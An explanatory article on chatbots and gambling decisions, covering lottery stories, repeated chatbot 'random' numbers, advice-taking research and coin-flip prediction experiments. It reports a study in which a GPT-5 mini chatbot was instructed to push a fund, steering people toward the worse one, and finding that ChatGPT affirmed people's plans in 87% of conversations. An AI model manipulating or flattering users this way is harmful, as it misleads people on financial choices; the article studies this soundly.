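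With enough players, every way of choosing lottery numbers eventually produces a winner, and a winner who ignored a chatbot can also make the news. In December 2026, RIA Novosti's *Жительница Ростовской области не послушала чат-бот и выиграла в лотерее* (2026) reported that Irina, from Russia's Rostov region, had won 4 million roubles. An AI tarot bot had repeatedly predicted that she would lose, but she played anyway and chose 9 and 13, her children's birthdays. She played regularly and had never before won more than 1,000 roubles, so predictions that she would lose would nearly always have been right. A month earlier, Life.ru's *Дочь помогла мужчине сорвать куш в лотерее, выбрав счастливые числа* (2026) reported that a man in North Carolina had won $100,000 in Powerball with numbers his daughter helped choose.

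Readers of such stories may want to try the method even if they don't think it improves their odds. The TechRadar journalist's first reaction to Carvey's win was to ask ChatGPT for numbers for the next day's draw, despite believing that the chatbot had no better chance than anyone else. It is unknown whether these stories also lead people to buy more tickets.

### Sharing a jackpot

The choice of numbers does affect how many people a winner would have to share the jackpot with. Powerball divides its jackpot equally among the tickets that match every number. In Carvey's draw, tickets from Missouri and Texas both matched. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Powerball winner* (2025) reports that each winner could take $410.3 million at once or $893.5 million over 29 years. A sole winner would have received twice as much.

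A winning ticket's expected share of the jackpot depends on how popular its line is. If other players choose independently and an average of *m* other tickets have the same line, the expected share is (1 − e^−*m*)/*m*. With 250 million lines in the draw, *m* is about 0.86 for a line of ordinary popularity. The table compares this line with ones that people choose more or less often.

| Popularity of the line | Other tickets expected to match it | Average share of the jackpot if it wins |
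|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of average | 0.09 | 96% |
| Average | 0.86 | 67% |
| Ten times average | 8.6 | 12% |
| A hundred times average | 86 | 1.2% |

All four lines have the same 1 in 292 million chance of winning the jackpot. Someone who avoids popular numbers gains only if they win the jackpot, because most smaller Powerball prizes are fixed no matter how many people win. California is an exception and divides a pool of money among its winners.

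Kachurka and Krawczyk likewise conclude that picking unpopular combinations can reduce a player's expected losses only slightly, and only in lotteries whose winners share a prize. They cite research in which "cold" numbers, which had not been drawn for a while, paid a little more than random ones. In a fair lottery, this advantage can only come from sharing the prize with fewer people.

*Can ChatGPT Help You Win The Lottery?* (Hayes, 2026), a post on a local radio station's website, suggests that AI can help players by choosing numbers that few others pick, so that they don't have to share a prize. This could work if the chatbot knows which numbers people favour. But if it gives thousands of users the same "unpopular" line and they all play it, they would have to share any prize it wins.

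### Two chatbots with the same numbers

The BetaNews journalist had found a reason to worry about this after asking two chatbots for random EuroMillions numbers. ChatGPT and, seconds later, a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek both gave 7, 14, 23, 35 and 42, with 3 and 9 as the two "lucky stars", the lottery's extra numbers. On a second attempt, both started with 8, 17 and 26 but then gave different numbers.

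EuroMillions has about 139.8 million possible lines, so two random lines have a 1 in 139.8 million chance of matching. The journalist would probably not have written the article if the lines had been different, and the same kind of selection makes winners so visible, but it is not enough to explain this result. Even if a million people had each compared two random lines, the chance that any of them would have seen a perfect match is below 1%. The second attempt was less extraordinary, but two random lines share three or more of their five main numbers only about once in 209 tries.

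A more likely explanation is that each chatbot produced some numbers more often than others, and that some of these numbers were the same across chatbots. A language model generates text one small piece at a time, using probabilities learned from existing text. If people often give 7 or 42 as an example of a random number, a model trained on their writing will tend to produce those numbers too. The choice can involve randomness and still be uneven, like the roll of a loaded die. Models from competing companies may have similar biases because their training texts overlap.

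Every line the two chatbots gave had one number below ten and one each from the teens, twenties, thirties and forties. Only about 4% of random EuroMillions lines are spread out this evenly. Kachurka and Krawczyk note that people expect a random combination to mix low and high numbers, as these lines do. A chatbot's favourites may therefore also be popular with players who choose their own numbers.

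When the journalist asked for an explanation, ChatGPT suggested that the two systems might share a starting point for generating random numbers, or might be reusing stored answers. Neither explanation fits separate systems run by competitors very well. The TechRadar article assumes that ChatGPT draws its numbers from a random number generator. Some chatbots can run a short program to do this, which would avoid the problem. But a player who sees only the finished line may not know whether the chatbot ran one.

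Two attempts by one journalist are too few to show how often chatbots repeat a line, and newer models may behave differently. If many users do receive the same numbers, each still has the usual chance of winning, but they all win or lose together. Suppose the five million chatbot-picked tickets consist of 500,000 different lines, each on ten tickets in the same draw. The expected number of $50,000 winners remains 5.5, but the chance of having any winners falls from 99.6% to about 42%. A chatbot that produced ten winners in one night might seem better at predicting the numbers than one that produced a single winner every few weeks.

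Fortune cookies have already led many lottery players to choose the same numbers. Betkyo's *The 2005 fortune cookie Powerball explained*, on an online casino's blog, describes the draw on 30 March 2005, when 110 tickets matched all five white balls but not the Powerball. Chance would have produced about three to five. Many of the players had used the numbers from a fortune cookie slip, 22, 28, 32, 33, 39 and 40, and only the 40 was wrong. The second prize was a fixed amount, so the winners did not have to share it, and the lottery had to pay out $19.4 million.

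If they had matched the Powerball, they would have had to split one jackpot. If 10,000 chatbot users, and nobody else, had played the winning numbers in Carvey's draw, each would have received an immediate payout of about $82,000, less than Carvey won with one number wrong.

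## How advice from people and machines changes decisions

Researchers who study advice usually ask people to estimate something, such as the number of coins in a jar, because people can move an estimate a little or a lot towards a recommendation. A player who is offered a set of lottery numbers can only accept or reject them. The estimation experiments measure how much people rely on advice and whether it makes them more confident. A few other experiments have given people advice from a machine and then recorded how much risk they took with money.

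### First estimate, advice, final estimate

Studies of advice usually use the judge-advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced, according to *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*. The judge is the person who decides, and the advisor is the source that recommends. For example, the judge looks at a jar of coins and estimates how many it holds. The judge then sees the advisor's estimate, usually on a computer screen, and gives a final estimate. Experimenters often ask for a confidence rating with each estimate, and some pay a bonus for accuracy.

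The weight of advice measures how far the judge moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the judge starts at 200 coins, the advisor says 300 and the judge settles on 240, the weight is 40/100, or 0.4. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1.

When the judge and advisor are about equally accurate, the judge does best on average by moving halfway to the advisor's estimate. Suppose the jar holds 260 coins. The judge's estimate of 200 is 60 too low and the advisor's 300 is 40 too high, but the midpoint of 250 is only 10 off because the two errors partly cancel.

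People typically move less than halfway from their own estimate toward the advice they receive. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.39, or 39% of the way to the advice. The true figure may be lower, because they found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished. Researchers also tend to count a move away from the advice as zero, which raises the average.

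The average weight people give to advice can hide what individuals do. If three people in ten adopt the advice outright and the other seven ignore it, the mean weight is 0.3, although nobody moved 30% of the way toward the advice. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes that researchers raised this problem years ago.

People seem to discount advice because they are confident in their first estimate and also have little trust in the advice, according to *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* Trust depends heavily on how the experimenter describes the advisor. Bailey and colleagues found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description was unfavourable, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it was favourable. The description predicted how far people moved better than anything else they tested, including people's age and gender.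 A chatbot with a reputation for being clever could therefore have more influence than a stranger, even on a question neither can answer.

### Paying for advice

A price, like a good description, may make people rely more on advice. Gino (2008) tested the effect of price in three experiments, reported in *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?* According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, students used paid advice more than free advice of the same quality, and used it still more when the price went up. Gino attributes this to the sunk cost fallacy, in which people try to justify money they have already spent. Someone who pays for a roulette tipping service might then follow its tips more closely than the same tips from a free chatbot.

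This finding calls for caution because other researchers have questioned the data in some of Gino's later papers. Many Co-Authors' *Living #136*, a page about where the 2008 paper's data came from, has no statement from the author. Powdthavee and Riyanto, who sold predictions of coin flips, provide separate evidence about paid advice in a game of pure chance.

### Surer after talking it over

Taking advice tends to make people both more accurate and more confident, according to *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*. Some of the extra confidence is justified. For example, if two people look at a jar and give similar estimates of how many objects it holds, each has more reason to trust their own estimate.

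But confidence can rise more than accuracy does. The psychologist Richard Gonzalez describes three studies he published with Heath in 1995, in which people became more overconfident in their knowledge after interacting with others. The best-fitting explanation was "rationale construction", meaning that people grew more confident because they had to explain or justify their choices, whether or not they learned anything from the other person.

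The same thing could happen in a conversation with a chatbot. A roulette player who types out why red seems due has to build an argument for red, and may find it more convincing afterwards even if the chatbot adds nothing. But Heath and Gonzalez studied questions of knowledge, and discussing bets on a roulette wheel might have a different effect.

### From distrust of algorithms to trust in chatbots

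Before chatbots, researchers disagreed about whether people trusted machines too little or too much. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) let people choose whether to tie their bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including some mistakes, were less willing to rely on it, even when it had done better than the person. This became known as algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues (2019) found the reverse, known as algorithm appreciation. People gave the same numerical advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm.

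Both results can be right. People in the 2019 experiments mostly had no record of mistakes to judge the algorithm by, and a good reputation was enough for them to rely on its advice. A roulette player who asks a chatbot for colours will see mistakes quickly, since 19 of every 37 predictions are wrong on average, but may also see a lucky run.

Recent studies mostly find that people do take chatbots' advice into account. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, asked 69 people to make forecasts for a fictional city and then revise them after receiving advice. When people saw two recommendations, one labelled as coming from a company's AI system and the other from a personal AI assistant, they gave about a third of the weight to their own first forecast and the rest to the advice. In the studies that Bailey and colleagues combined, people gave their first estimate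 about 61% of the weight on average, but few of those studies gave people more than one recommendation.

People also follow chatbots when the advice is wrong. AI Productivity's *UPenn Study* describes experiments in which Shaw and Nave gave 359 people reasoning and knowledge questions and let them consult ChatGPT. People gave the same answer as ChatGPT 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong. The second figure overstates ChatGPT's influence, because some people would have made the same mistake without help.

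A chatbot may not need to give reasons to influence a decision. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people judged whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT's advice affected their answers whether or not an argument came with it. If gambling works the same way, telling a roulette player to bet on red could influence them as much with no explanation as with a detailed one.

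*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a chatbot can change a financial decision. Participants chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index but had different fees. One charged less to buy in, and the other took a smaller share of the money at the end. For any given amount invested, one fund paid more whatever the market did.

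Suppose an investor pays in €100. One fund charges €1 up front and takes 5% at the end, so the investor gets 95% of the final value of €99, the same as investing €94.05 without fees. The other charges €3 up front and takes 2% at the end, which is the same as investing €95.06 without fees. The index multiplies both amounts equally, so the second fund is always better for this investor.

Greubel and colleagues instructed a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to promote one fund, chosen at random. Compared with people who got no advice, the share who chose the better fund was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted it and 29.3 points lower when the chatbot promoted the worse one. People who earned a commission for persuading investors influenced choices less in both directions. Presenting the chatbot as a service of a bank with a financial interest in the choice made little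 difference.

Chatbots don't always influence people more than human advisers do. In *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, a student thesis about a game of trust, participants did not follow one significantly more often than the other. The chatbot in the fund experiment had an argument about fees that most people could not easily check. Greubel and colleagues found that the chatbot's arguments scored higher for persuasiveness than the human advisers' did, but the scores came from GPT-5 mini, the model the chatbot was based on.

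### When the advisor has nothing to know

Someone estimating the number of coins in a jar has good reason to listen to another person who has looked at it, because that person may have counted better. Averaging the two estimates can also cancel out some of their errors. Advice on a fair coin flip offers neither benefit, because the adviser has no information about the outcome and there is no midpoint between heads and tails.

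For these reasons, the average weight of 0.39 does not predict how many players will follow a roulette tip. The weight of advice could still measure how much a tip changes the stake. If a player plans to bet €10, the chatbot suggests €20 and the player bets €14, the weight is 0.4, as it was with the coins. On a single-zero wheel, the average loss on that bet rises from 27 to 38 cents.

People may resist advice less when they can't work out the answer themselves. When Bailey and colleagues looked only at advisors with a neutral description, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. This may not hold for roulette, because a stock forecaster might know something useful but a roulette forecaster can't.

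*When Good Advice is Ignored* (Ronayne and Sgroi, 2018) compared luck and skill more directly. Its 1,500 participants did tasks of both kinds, and their results determined their chance of winning a bonus. About a quarter ignored advice that would have improved this chance, and people followed good advice less often when the task depended on skill. Pride may make people less willing to take advice about their performance than about their luck. But the advice was worth taking even in the luck-based task.

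Larger sums may also change how people respond to advice. *Ignoring Advice*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes research on 114 episodes of *Affari Tuoi*, the Italian version of the game show *Deal or No Deal*. Contestants could ask the audience to vote on a decision. Their decisions tended to agree with the vote, but the relationship was not statistically significant. People with a lot to win may make up their own minds, or 114 episodes may be too few to detect a modest influence.

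Advisors can also recommend how much risk to take, whether or not they claim to know what will happen. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) used a model from DeepSeek to write strategies for gambles played once or many times. Texts based on these strategies changed people's willingness to take risks in medical, financial and marketing scenarios. Because the decisions were hypothetical, they may not show what people would do with their own money.

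### A robot that urged people to keep going

In Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues' *The Robot Made Me Do It*, a robot encouraged some students to take more risk. The students inflated 30 balloons on a computer screen, earning one penny for each pump. They could stop and bank the money, but lost that balloon's earnings if it burst. One group of 60 worked alone, and another 60 worked beside a 1.2-metre robot called Pepper, which gave the instructions and then stayed silent. For the remaining 59, the robot also made remarks such as "Why did you stop pumping?" when a student stopped before 50 pumps or when a balloon burst.

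A balloon was equally likely to burst on any pump from the first to the 128th. Its chance of surviving *n* pumps was therefore (128 − *n*)/128, and a student who planned to stop after *n* pumps would earn an average of *n* × (128 − *n*)/128 pence.

| Planned number of pumps | Chance of banking the money | Average earnings per balloon |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 84% | 16.9p |
| 30 | 77% | 23.0p |
| 50 | 61% | 30.5p |
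| 64 | 50% | 32.0p |
| 90 | 30% | 26.7p |

The median number of pumps among students with the talking robot was 1.23 times that of students who worked alone, and their median number of burst balloons was 1.38 times as high. They still earned about 20% more on average, because average earnings rise with the number of pumps, up to 64 pumps. The extra risk was therefore reasonable, at least for anyone who wanted to earn as much as possible. The silent robot had almost no effect on pumps, bursts or earnings, so the talking robot's encouragement seems to have mattered, not just its presence.

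After a burst, the typical student who worked alone made 19% fewer pumps on the next balloon, while students with the talking robot did not cut back. Someone who does not know how strong the balloons are might sensibly become more careful after a burst, whereas a roulette player already knows the odds. But a machine that stops players getting discouraged after a loss could keep them betting longer.

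The balloon task rewards risk up to a point, but the same risk-taking would cost the students money at roulette. The students also were not risking their own money, and the robot never claimed to know when a balloon would burst. About 86% of the students were women, and Hanoch and colleagues suggest that men, who tend to take more risks, might have responded more strongly.

### A chatbot before a gamble on 64 cards

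*AI and Decision-Making Under Risk*, a master's thesis (Bagnari de Seabra, 2024), comes closest to a trial of chatbot advice before a bet on chance. Bagnari de Seabra randomly assigned people to play a card game with or without a chatbot. Each player saw 64 face-down cards, one of them a losing card, and decided how many to turn over. Each card was worth 20 cents, but a player who turned over the losing card got nothing for that round.

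The calculation is the same as for the balloons. A player who turns over *k* cards has a *k*/64 chance of hitting the losing card, so average winnings are 0.20 × *k* × (64 − *k*)/64 euros. They peak at €3.20 for 32 cards. Which cards the player picks makes no difference, and no advisor could know where the losing card was, but advice about how many to turn over could help.

After a practice round, everyone played two rounds. People in the chatbot group could use OpenAI's GPT-4o in both rounds and were told to consult it before deciding. Bagnari de Seabra had set it up to ask how much risk they liked and then give advice based on that preference and expected winnings. Afterwards, a raffle decided which players received the money they had won.

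| | Average cards, no chatbot | Average cards, chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 26.2 | 28.0 |
| Round 2 | 23.4 | 28.4 |

The overall difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051), but the difference in the second round was significant. People without the chatbot turned over fewer cards in that round, mainly if they had won nothing in the first, while those with the chatbot barely changed how many they turned over. This resembles the balloon experiment, where students with the talking robot did not become more cautious after a burst.

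People may have taken more risk partly because they followed sensible advice. In the second round, 25% of the chatbot group chose exactly 32 cards, compared with 5% of the others. Three-quarters of the conversations included a request for a strategy. Moving from 23.4 to 28.4 cards raises a player's average winnings from about €2.97 to €3.16, so the extra risk was again worth taking on average.

Bagnari de Seabra considers two other explanations. People may have felt less responsible for a loss after consulting the chatbot, or the chatbot may have made them more confident. The experiment measured neither responsibility nor confidence, so it can't settle the question. People who exchanged more messages with the chatbot did turn over more cards, but the kind of player who asks more questions may also be the kind who turns over more cards.

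The result for the number of cards also depends on who was excluded. Of the 145 people who finished, Bagnari de Seabra excluded seven because they had chosen more than 52 cards in a round. The group sizes show that six of the seven had played without the chatbot. The published averages imply that the seven turned over about 45 cards per round, so excluding them made the group without the chatbot look more cautious. Including them would reduce the gap between the groups, averaged over both rounds, from 3.4 cards to roughly 2.

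More than half of the 301 people who started the survey did not finish it. Those in the chatbot group who did finish took 16 minutes on average, compared with 6 minutes for the others, so people who dislike chatbots may have been more likely to drop out of that group. The thesis is therefore suggestive evidence that a chatbot can change how much risk people take in a game of chance. It did not test what happens when a roulette player asks a chatbot whether to bet on red or black. The chatbot gave advice on how much to risk and did not predict outcomes, and the players risked only their winnings.

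Two earlier experiments described in the thesis were closer to betting on predictions. Folomeeva and colleagues (2022) gave people stock-trading recommendations from either an AI or an "expert trader". Those with the AI were willing to risk more, but only when they agreed with its recommendation. In a basketball betting task by Elder and colleagues (2024), people with an unreliable AI took more risk than those with a reliable one. Knowledge can help people predict stocks and basketball games, so neither result shows how people would respond to a prediction about a coin flip.

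People may take more risks when they merely believe an AI is helping them. Neuroscience News' *Placebo Effect* describes an experiment in which researchers told people that an AI application would improve their mental abilities during a virtual card game. They took more risks, although no AI was helping them. Robin Welsch of Aalto University, quoted in *AI skews people's expectations and encourages riskier decision making*, attributes this to people's expectations and not to any noticeable improvement. Since these players thought their own abilities had improved, the result may be better evidence of an illusion of control than of trust in a machine's predictions.

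### Splitting a lottery prize

A chatbot can also impress people without changing what they do with money. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 572 people after exclusions. Of these, 423 entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest didn't discuss it with anyone. Maier and colleagues promised to divide the winner's money as the winner had chosen.

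| | ChatGPT | Another person | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Average confidence in the decision | 82.7 | 83.4 | 78.7 |

People rated ChatGPT as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisors and its advice as more convincing. ChatGPT also wrote about eight times as many words. But donations and confidence ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. The evidence for no effect was weak to moderate, so ChatGPT might still have lowered donations by a few pounds or made people slightly more confident.

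The two kinds of advisor may have had similar effects partly because they recommended similar donations. When they named an amount, it averaged £36.70 for ChatGPT and £35.90 for people. When Maier and colleagues asked the model how it would split the money, without a conversation, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it seems to have adapted to the person it was advising. It affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, while human advisors did so in 47%.

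The advisors suggested giving more than most people gave, so their similar recommendations don't explain why people who got advice donated no more than those who got none. People may already have had firm views about how much to give. Among those with an advisor, the amount they named before the conversation very strongly predicted their final decision.

A gambler may have a firm view about how much to stake, perhaps because of a fixed budget for the evening, but seldom has as good a reason to prefer red to black. A chatbot could therefore easily change the gambler's choice of colour without changing the stake. The charity experiment can't test this, because nobody chose how much to bet, and confidence in a fair split is different from confidence in winning. A chatbot that tends to affirm people's plans might also have more influence on a player who already wants to raise the stake than on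 one who asks it to pick a colour.

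## Paying for predictions of coin flips

Asking a chatbot to predict the next roulette colour is different from asking it to estimate the number of coins in a jar or suggest how much to risk. Powdthavee and Riyanto studied predictions of pure chance by selling students sealed forecasts of coin flips.

### Five flips and five envelopes

The students, 177 in Thailand and 201 in Singapore, each bet on five coin flips. They started with 100 tokens in Thailand and 300 in Singapore, and had to stake at least 10 on each flip. A correct bet won the number of tokens staked, and a wrong bet lost that number. Every 50 tokens left at the end were worth one Singapore dollar, or about 90 US cents.

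To convince everyone that the flips were fair, Powdthavee and Riyanto used the students' own coins and changed the coin after the second and fourth flips. A different student flipped the coin in front of the room each time.

Every desk had five numbered envelopes, one for each flip, each containing a prediction of heads or tails. Before betting, a student could pay 10 tokens to open that round's envelope. Students who did not pay could open it for free after the flip, so they too could see how accurate their predictions were. Powdthavee and Riyanto did not say who made the predictions or how.

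A fair coin with an even-money payout has no house edge, so students' bets broke even on average, whatever their size. Only the predictions had an expected cost. Buying all five took half of a student's starting tokens in Thailand and a sixth in Singapore.

### How to produce a perfect record

Some students saw a run of correct predictions because Powdthavee and Riyanto had split the forecasts. Half the students got a prediction of heads in their first envelope, and half got tails. Each half was then split the same way for the second envelope, and so on. The tree shows 16 students over four flips that land heads, heads, tails, heads.

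```
16 students
├── 8 have tails: wrong
└── 8 have heads: correct
    ├── 4 have tails: wrong
    └── 4 have heads: two correct in a row
        ├── 2 have heads: wrong
        └── 2 have tails: three correct in a row
            ├── 1 has tails: wrong
            └── 1 has heads: four correct in a row
```

Four flips can come out in 2⁴ = 16 ways, and each of the 16 students has a set of envelopes predicting a different one. However the coins land, one student sees four correct predictions, another sees four wrong ones, and the other 14 see a mixture. The student with the perfect record does not see the other 15 sets of envelopes. The fifth prediction is still as likely to be wrong as right.

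Across all sessions, 191 of the 378 students saw a correct first prediction, 92 saw two in a row, 48 saw three and 23 saw four. The British magician Derren Brown used the same method on television in 2008 to show one person six winning horse-race predictions in a row.

A chatbot that calls spins for enough roulette players will also give some of them a perfect record, without anyone planning it.

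### Who bought the predictions

Before seeing any results, 55 of the 378 students (15%) bought the first prediction. Powdthavee and Riyanto analysed these students separately, because they might have misunderstood the game or believed from the start that coins are predictable. The table shows what the other 323 did if all their predictions so far had been correct.

| Round | Students with only correct predictions so far | Number who bought the next one | Share |
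|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 160 | 14 | 9% |
| 3 | 81 | 14 | 17% |
| 4 | 42 | 13 | 31% |
| 5 | 22 | 10 | 45% |

The article's text gives 43% for the last round, which matches the share when counting the one first-round buyer with a perfect record. Among students who had seen both correct and wrong predictions, only about 1% to 4% bought a prediction.

Students saw a good record by chance, so the difference is strong evidence that the record itself led them to buy. After Powdthavee and Riyanto adjusted for factors such as gender and tokens left, a perfect record raised the probability of buying by about 6 percentage points in round 2 and 27 points in round 5. The size of the effect is less certain because the last row has only 22 students, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 65%.

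Most buyers bet with the prediction: 16 of 19 in round 2, 16 of 18 in round 3, 17 of 22 in round 4 and 21 of 29 in round 5. Overall, 80% did so, compared with the 50% expected if buyers had ignored the predictions. After two heads in a row, students were 31 percentage points less likely to bet on heads, as the gambler's fallacy would suggest, but buyers whose envelope contained a prediction of heads still tended to bet on heads.

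A run of wrong predictions could also lead students to buy the next one. After four wrong predictions in a row, 17% of students bought the fifth, and they tended to bet against it, as if the envelopes were reliably wrong. But buyers who had seen two wrong predictions tended to follow the third, so the pattern is inconsistent, and it is based on very few students.

Students who bought a prediction and then lost their bet were much less likely to buy the next one. A good record of predictions influenced students with high scores on a probability test about as much as it influenced others. The effect was also similar in Thailand, where a prediction cost a tenth of the starting tokens, and in Singapore, where it cost only a thirtieth.

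### Was it foolish to buy?

A student could buy a prediction without believing in it. Powdthavee and Riyanto suggest that some students may have wanted something to blame if they lost. Others may have feared that they would regret skipping a prediction that turned out to be right. Some students said they bought predictions out of curiosity, but this is a weaker explanation because they could open the envelope for free a few minutes later.

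The students in Singapore explained their decisions in a questionnaire. Those who had received four correct predictions mostly cited them, with answers such as "The past predictions were correct." One student whose prediction had failed wrote, "I am stupid to buy it."

A student might also have suspected a trick. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that the experimenters can somehow foresee every flip. Four correct predictions in a row happen by luck one time in 16, so after seeing them this student should update the 1% as follows:

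P(foresight | four correct) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/16) = 14%

The fifth prediction then has about a 57% chance of being right, because it is certain to be right if the experimenters have foresight and has a 50% chance if they don't. Following it on a bet of 100 tokens gains 14 on average, more than the price of 10. After a single correct prediction, the same student should put the chance of foresight at 2%, so buying the next one is not worth the price. A slight suspicion of foresight could therefore produce the rising purchases in the table without any mistake about probability.

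Powdthavee and Riyanto accept that they can't rule out the possibility that some students suspected trickery. They argue against it on the grounds that students mentioned the accuracy of past predictions and not trickery, but a suspicious student could easily have given the same answer. Such a student would still have had an illusion of predictability, but with some reason for it.

### Why a lucky streak can look like skill

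*The Gambler's and Hot-Hand Fallacies* (Rabin and Vayanos, 2010) offers a theory of how such beliefs form. In its example, an investor watches a fund manager's results, which depend partly on ability and partly on luck. The investor wrongly believes that luck evens out quickly, which is the gambler's fallacy. A long run of good results therefore seems too unlikely to be luck, and the investor concludes that the manager is skilled.

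In the coin experiments that Rabin and Vayanos draw on, people act as if a fair coin lands on the opposite side from the previous flip about 60% of the time. Someone who thinks this way about fund managers would give an average manager a 0.5 × 0.4³ = 3.2% chance of four good years in a row, when the true chance is 0.5⁴ = 6.25%.

Suppose that one manager in 20 is skilled and has a good year 80% of the time. After four good years, the chance that the manager is skilled is 26%. An investor who underestimates the role of luck, but is right about skilled managers, would put it at 40%. In the full model, the investor also thinks that ability can change over time. After a short streak, the investor mainly expects the manager's luck to turn. If the streak continues, the investor becomes more convinced of the manager's ability and expects it to last.

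The model gives a different result for a coin that people know is fair. The coin has no hidden ability for them to discover, so they are left with the gambler's fallacy and expect the streak to end. Rabin and Vayanos write that the hot-hand belief tends to arise when people are unsure what produces the results, which is common when human skill is involved.

Students who had received only correct predictions tended to buy predictions and follow them. A student who was certain that the envelopes were useless, but prone to the gambler's fallacy, would instead expect a wrong prediction after four correct ones, and might even buy the fifth to bet against it.

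Whether this contradicts the model depends on how certain the students were. Powdthavee and Riyanto called the result consistent with Rabin and Vayanos in an earlier working paper on the experiment, *Why Do People Pay for Useless Advice?*, but their published abstract describes it as "in contrast to the theoretical suggestions made in the literature". The students had good reason to trust the coins, but they did not know where the predictions came from. If they were unsure about the envelopes, the model can explain why a streak impressed them.

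Powdthavee and Riyanto point out that the 323 students in their main analysis did not buy the first prediction, which suggests that they thought it was worthless. But a student who saw a 1% chance that the predictions worked would not have bought it either, since following it would gain an average of only one token on a bet of 100.

### Explaining the trick

One way to settle the question is to tell students how the predictions were made. Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024) did this in *When Transparency Fails*, which reports a larger version of the experiment with 750 students in Singapore. Some students saw a tree diagram of the split predictions before their first bet, while the others learned nothing about the method.

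The groups also differed in who received the payment. Some students paid the experimenters 10 points (20 Singapore cents) for a prediction, as before, while others got one by donating 10 points to the aid charity CARE International. The table shows how many students paid or donated for the next prediction when all their earlier ones had been correct.

| Correct predictions so far | Payment, method hidden | Payment, method explained | Donation, method hidden | Donation, method explained |
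|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 of 94 (16%) | 10 of 99 (10%) | 23 of 80 (29%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| 2 | 10 of 45 (22%) | 11 of 50 (22%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 12 of 43 (28%) |
| 3 | 6 of 22 (27%) | 3 of 25 (12%) | 13 of 19 (68%) | 6 of 19 (32%) |
| 4 | 4 of 11 (36%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 5 of 11 (45%) |

The first column repeats the earlier finding that purchases rise as the streak gets longer. Unlike the earlier table, this one includes students who had bought the first prediction. Their instruction sheet referred at one point to "the expert's prediction", and this wording may also have encouraged them.

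Powdthavee and colleagues conclude that explaining the method reduced students' belief in the predictions. The evidence from students who paid is weak, because only six of those with four correct predictions bought the fifth. Even if the explanation had made no difference, there would be about a 28% chance that at least four of the six came from the group that didn't receive it. After two correct predictions, 22% of students in each group bought the next one.

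Powdthavee and colleagues' statistical model, which compares students with a perfect record to those with a mixed one, gives similar results. In round 3, a perfect record raised purchases by 16 points when the method was hidden and by 21 points when students knew it. In round 5, the increases were 25 and 9 points. The difference between the hidden-method and known-method groups was not statistically significant in any round.

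After three or four correct predictions, explaining the method roughly halved the share of students who took the next one, whether they had to pay or donate. Among payers and donors combined, 46% of students who had received three correct predictions and did not know the method took the fourth, compared with 20% of those who knew it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50.

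The explanation therefore probably helped, but 11 of the 50 students with two correct predictions still paid for a third. These purchases are harder to explain with Rabin and Vayanos's model than the original result, at least if the students understood the tree, because they knew that the coin was fair and that the predictions were arbitrary.

Students' bets on the coin itself raise a similar problem. Across all four groups, students were 16 percentage points less likely to bet on heads after two heads in a row, but 14 points more likely after four. The model predicts this switch when people are unsure what produces the results, but not when they know the coin is fair. The evidence from long streaks is weak because everyone in a session saw the same flips, and the 74 students who saw four heads came from only a few sessions.

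### Why donate for a prediction?

Students were clearly more willing to donate than to pay for predictions. Generosity may explain some of this, since even students with a mixed record were 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to donate than to pay in the last two rounds. But generosity alone doesn't explain why donations rose so steeply as the record of correct predictions improved. When the method was hidden, nine of the ten students with four correct predictions donated for the fifth, while four of the eleven students asked to pay for it did. A gap that large in this direction would appear by chance less than 2% of the time.

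Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that students were making a "karmic investment", doing a good deed in the hope that their luck would continue. This would be closer to an illusion of control than an illusion of predictability, because the donor hopes to influence what happens next. Students also answered questions about karma, such as whether everyone eventually gets what they deserve. Their answers were not associated with whether they took a prediction. This counts against the idea, although the analysis combined donors and payers.

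A streak of correct predictions may also have put students in a good mood or made them want to give something back. Powdthavee and colleagues reply that students who paid tended to follow the predictions and bet more, which generosity would not explain. But a student who paid for either of these reasons might still follow the prediction, since it is as good a way as any to choose between heads and tails.

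### Hiring an expert to call the coin

People also pay for predictions when they can choose between forecasters. Powdthavee and Riyanto describe an experiment by Huber, Kirchler and Stöckl (2010) in which participants could choose a risk-free investment or a risky one that depended on a coin flip. Those who took the risk could call heads or tails themselves or pay an "expert", whose calls were random. People who hired experts tended to pick ones who had been right before. Those who made their own calls became less likely to choose heads after a run of heads. Participants seemed to expect an expert's success to continue but a run of heads to end.

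Powdthavee and Riyanto see several weaknesses in this experiment. A computer generated the flips, so participants may have doubted that the coin was fair. Huber and colleagues also presented the task as an investment, which may have made the experts seem skilled. Hiring a new expert cost an extra fee, so some people may have kept the same one to save money. The fee could explain why they stayed with an expert, but not why they first picked a successful one.

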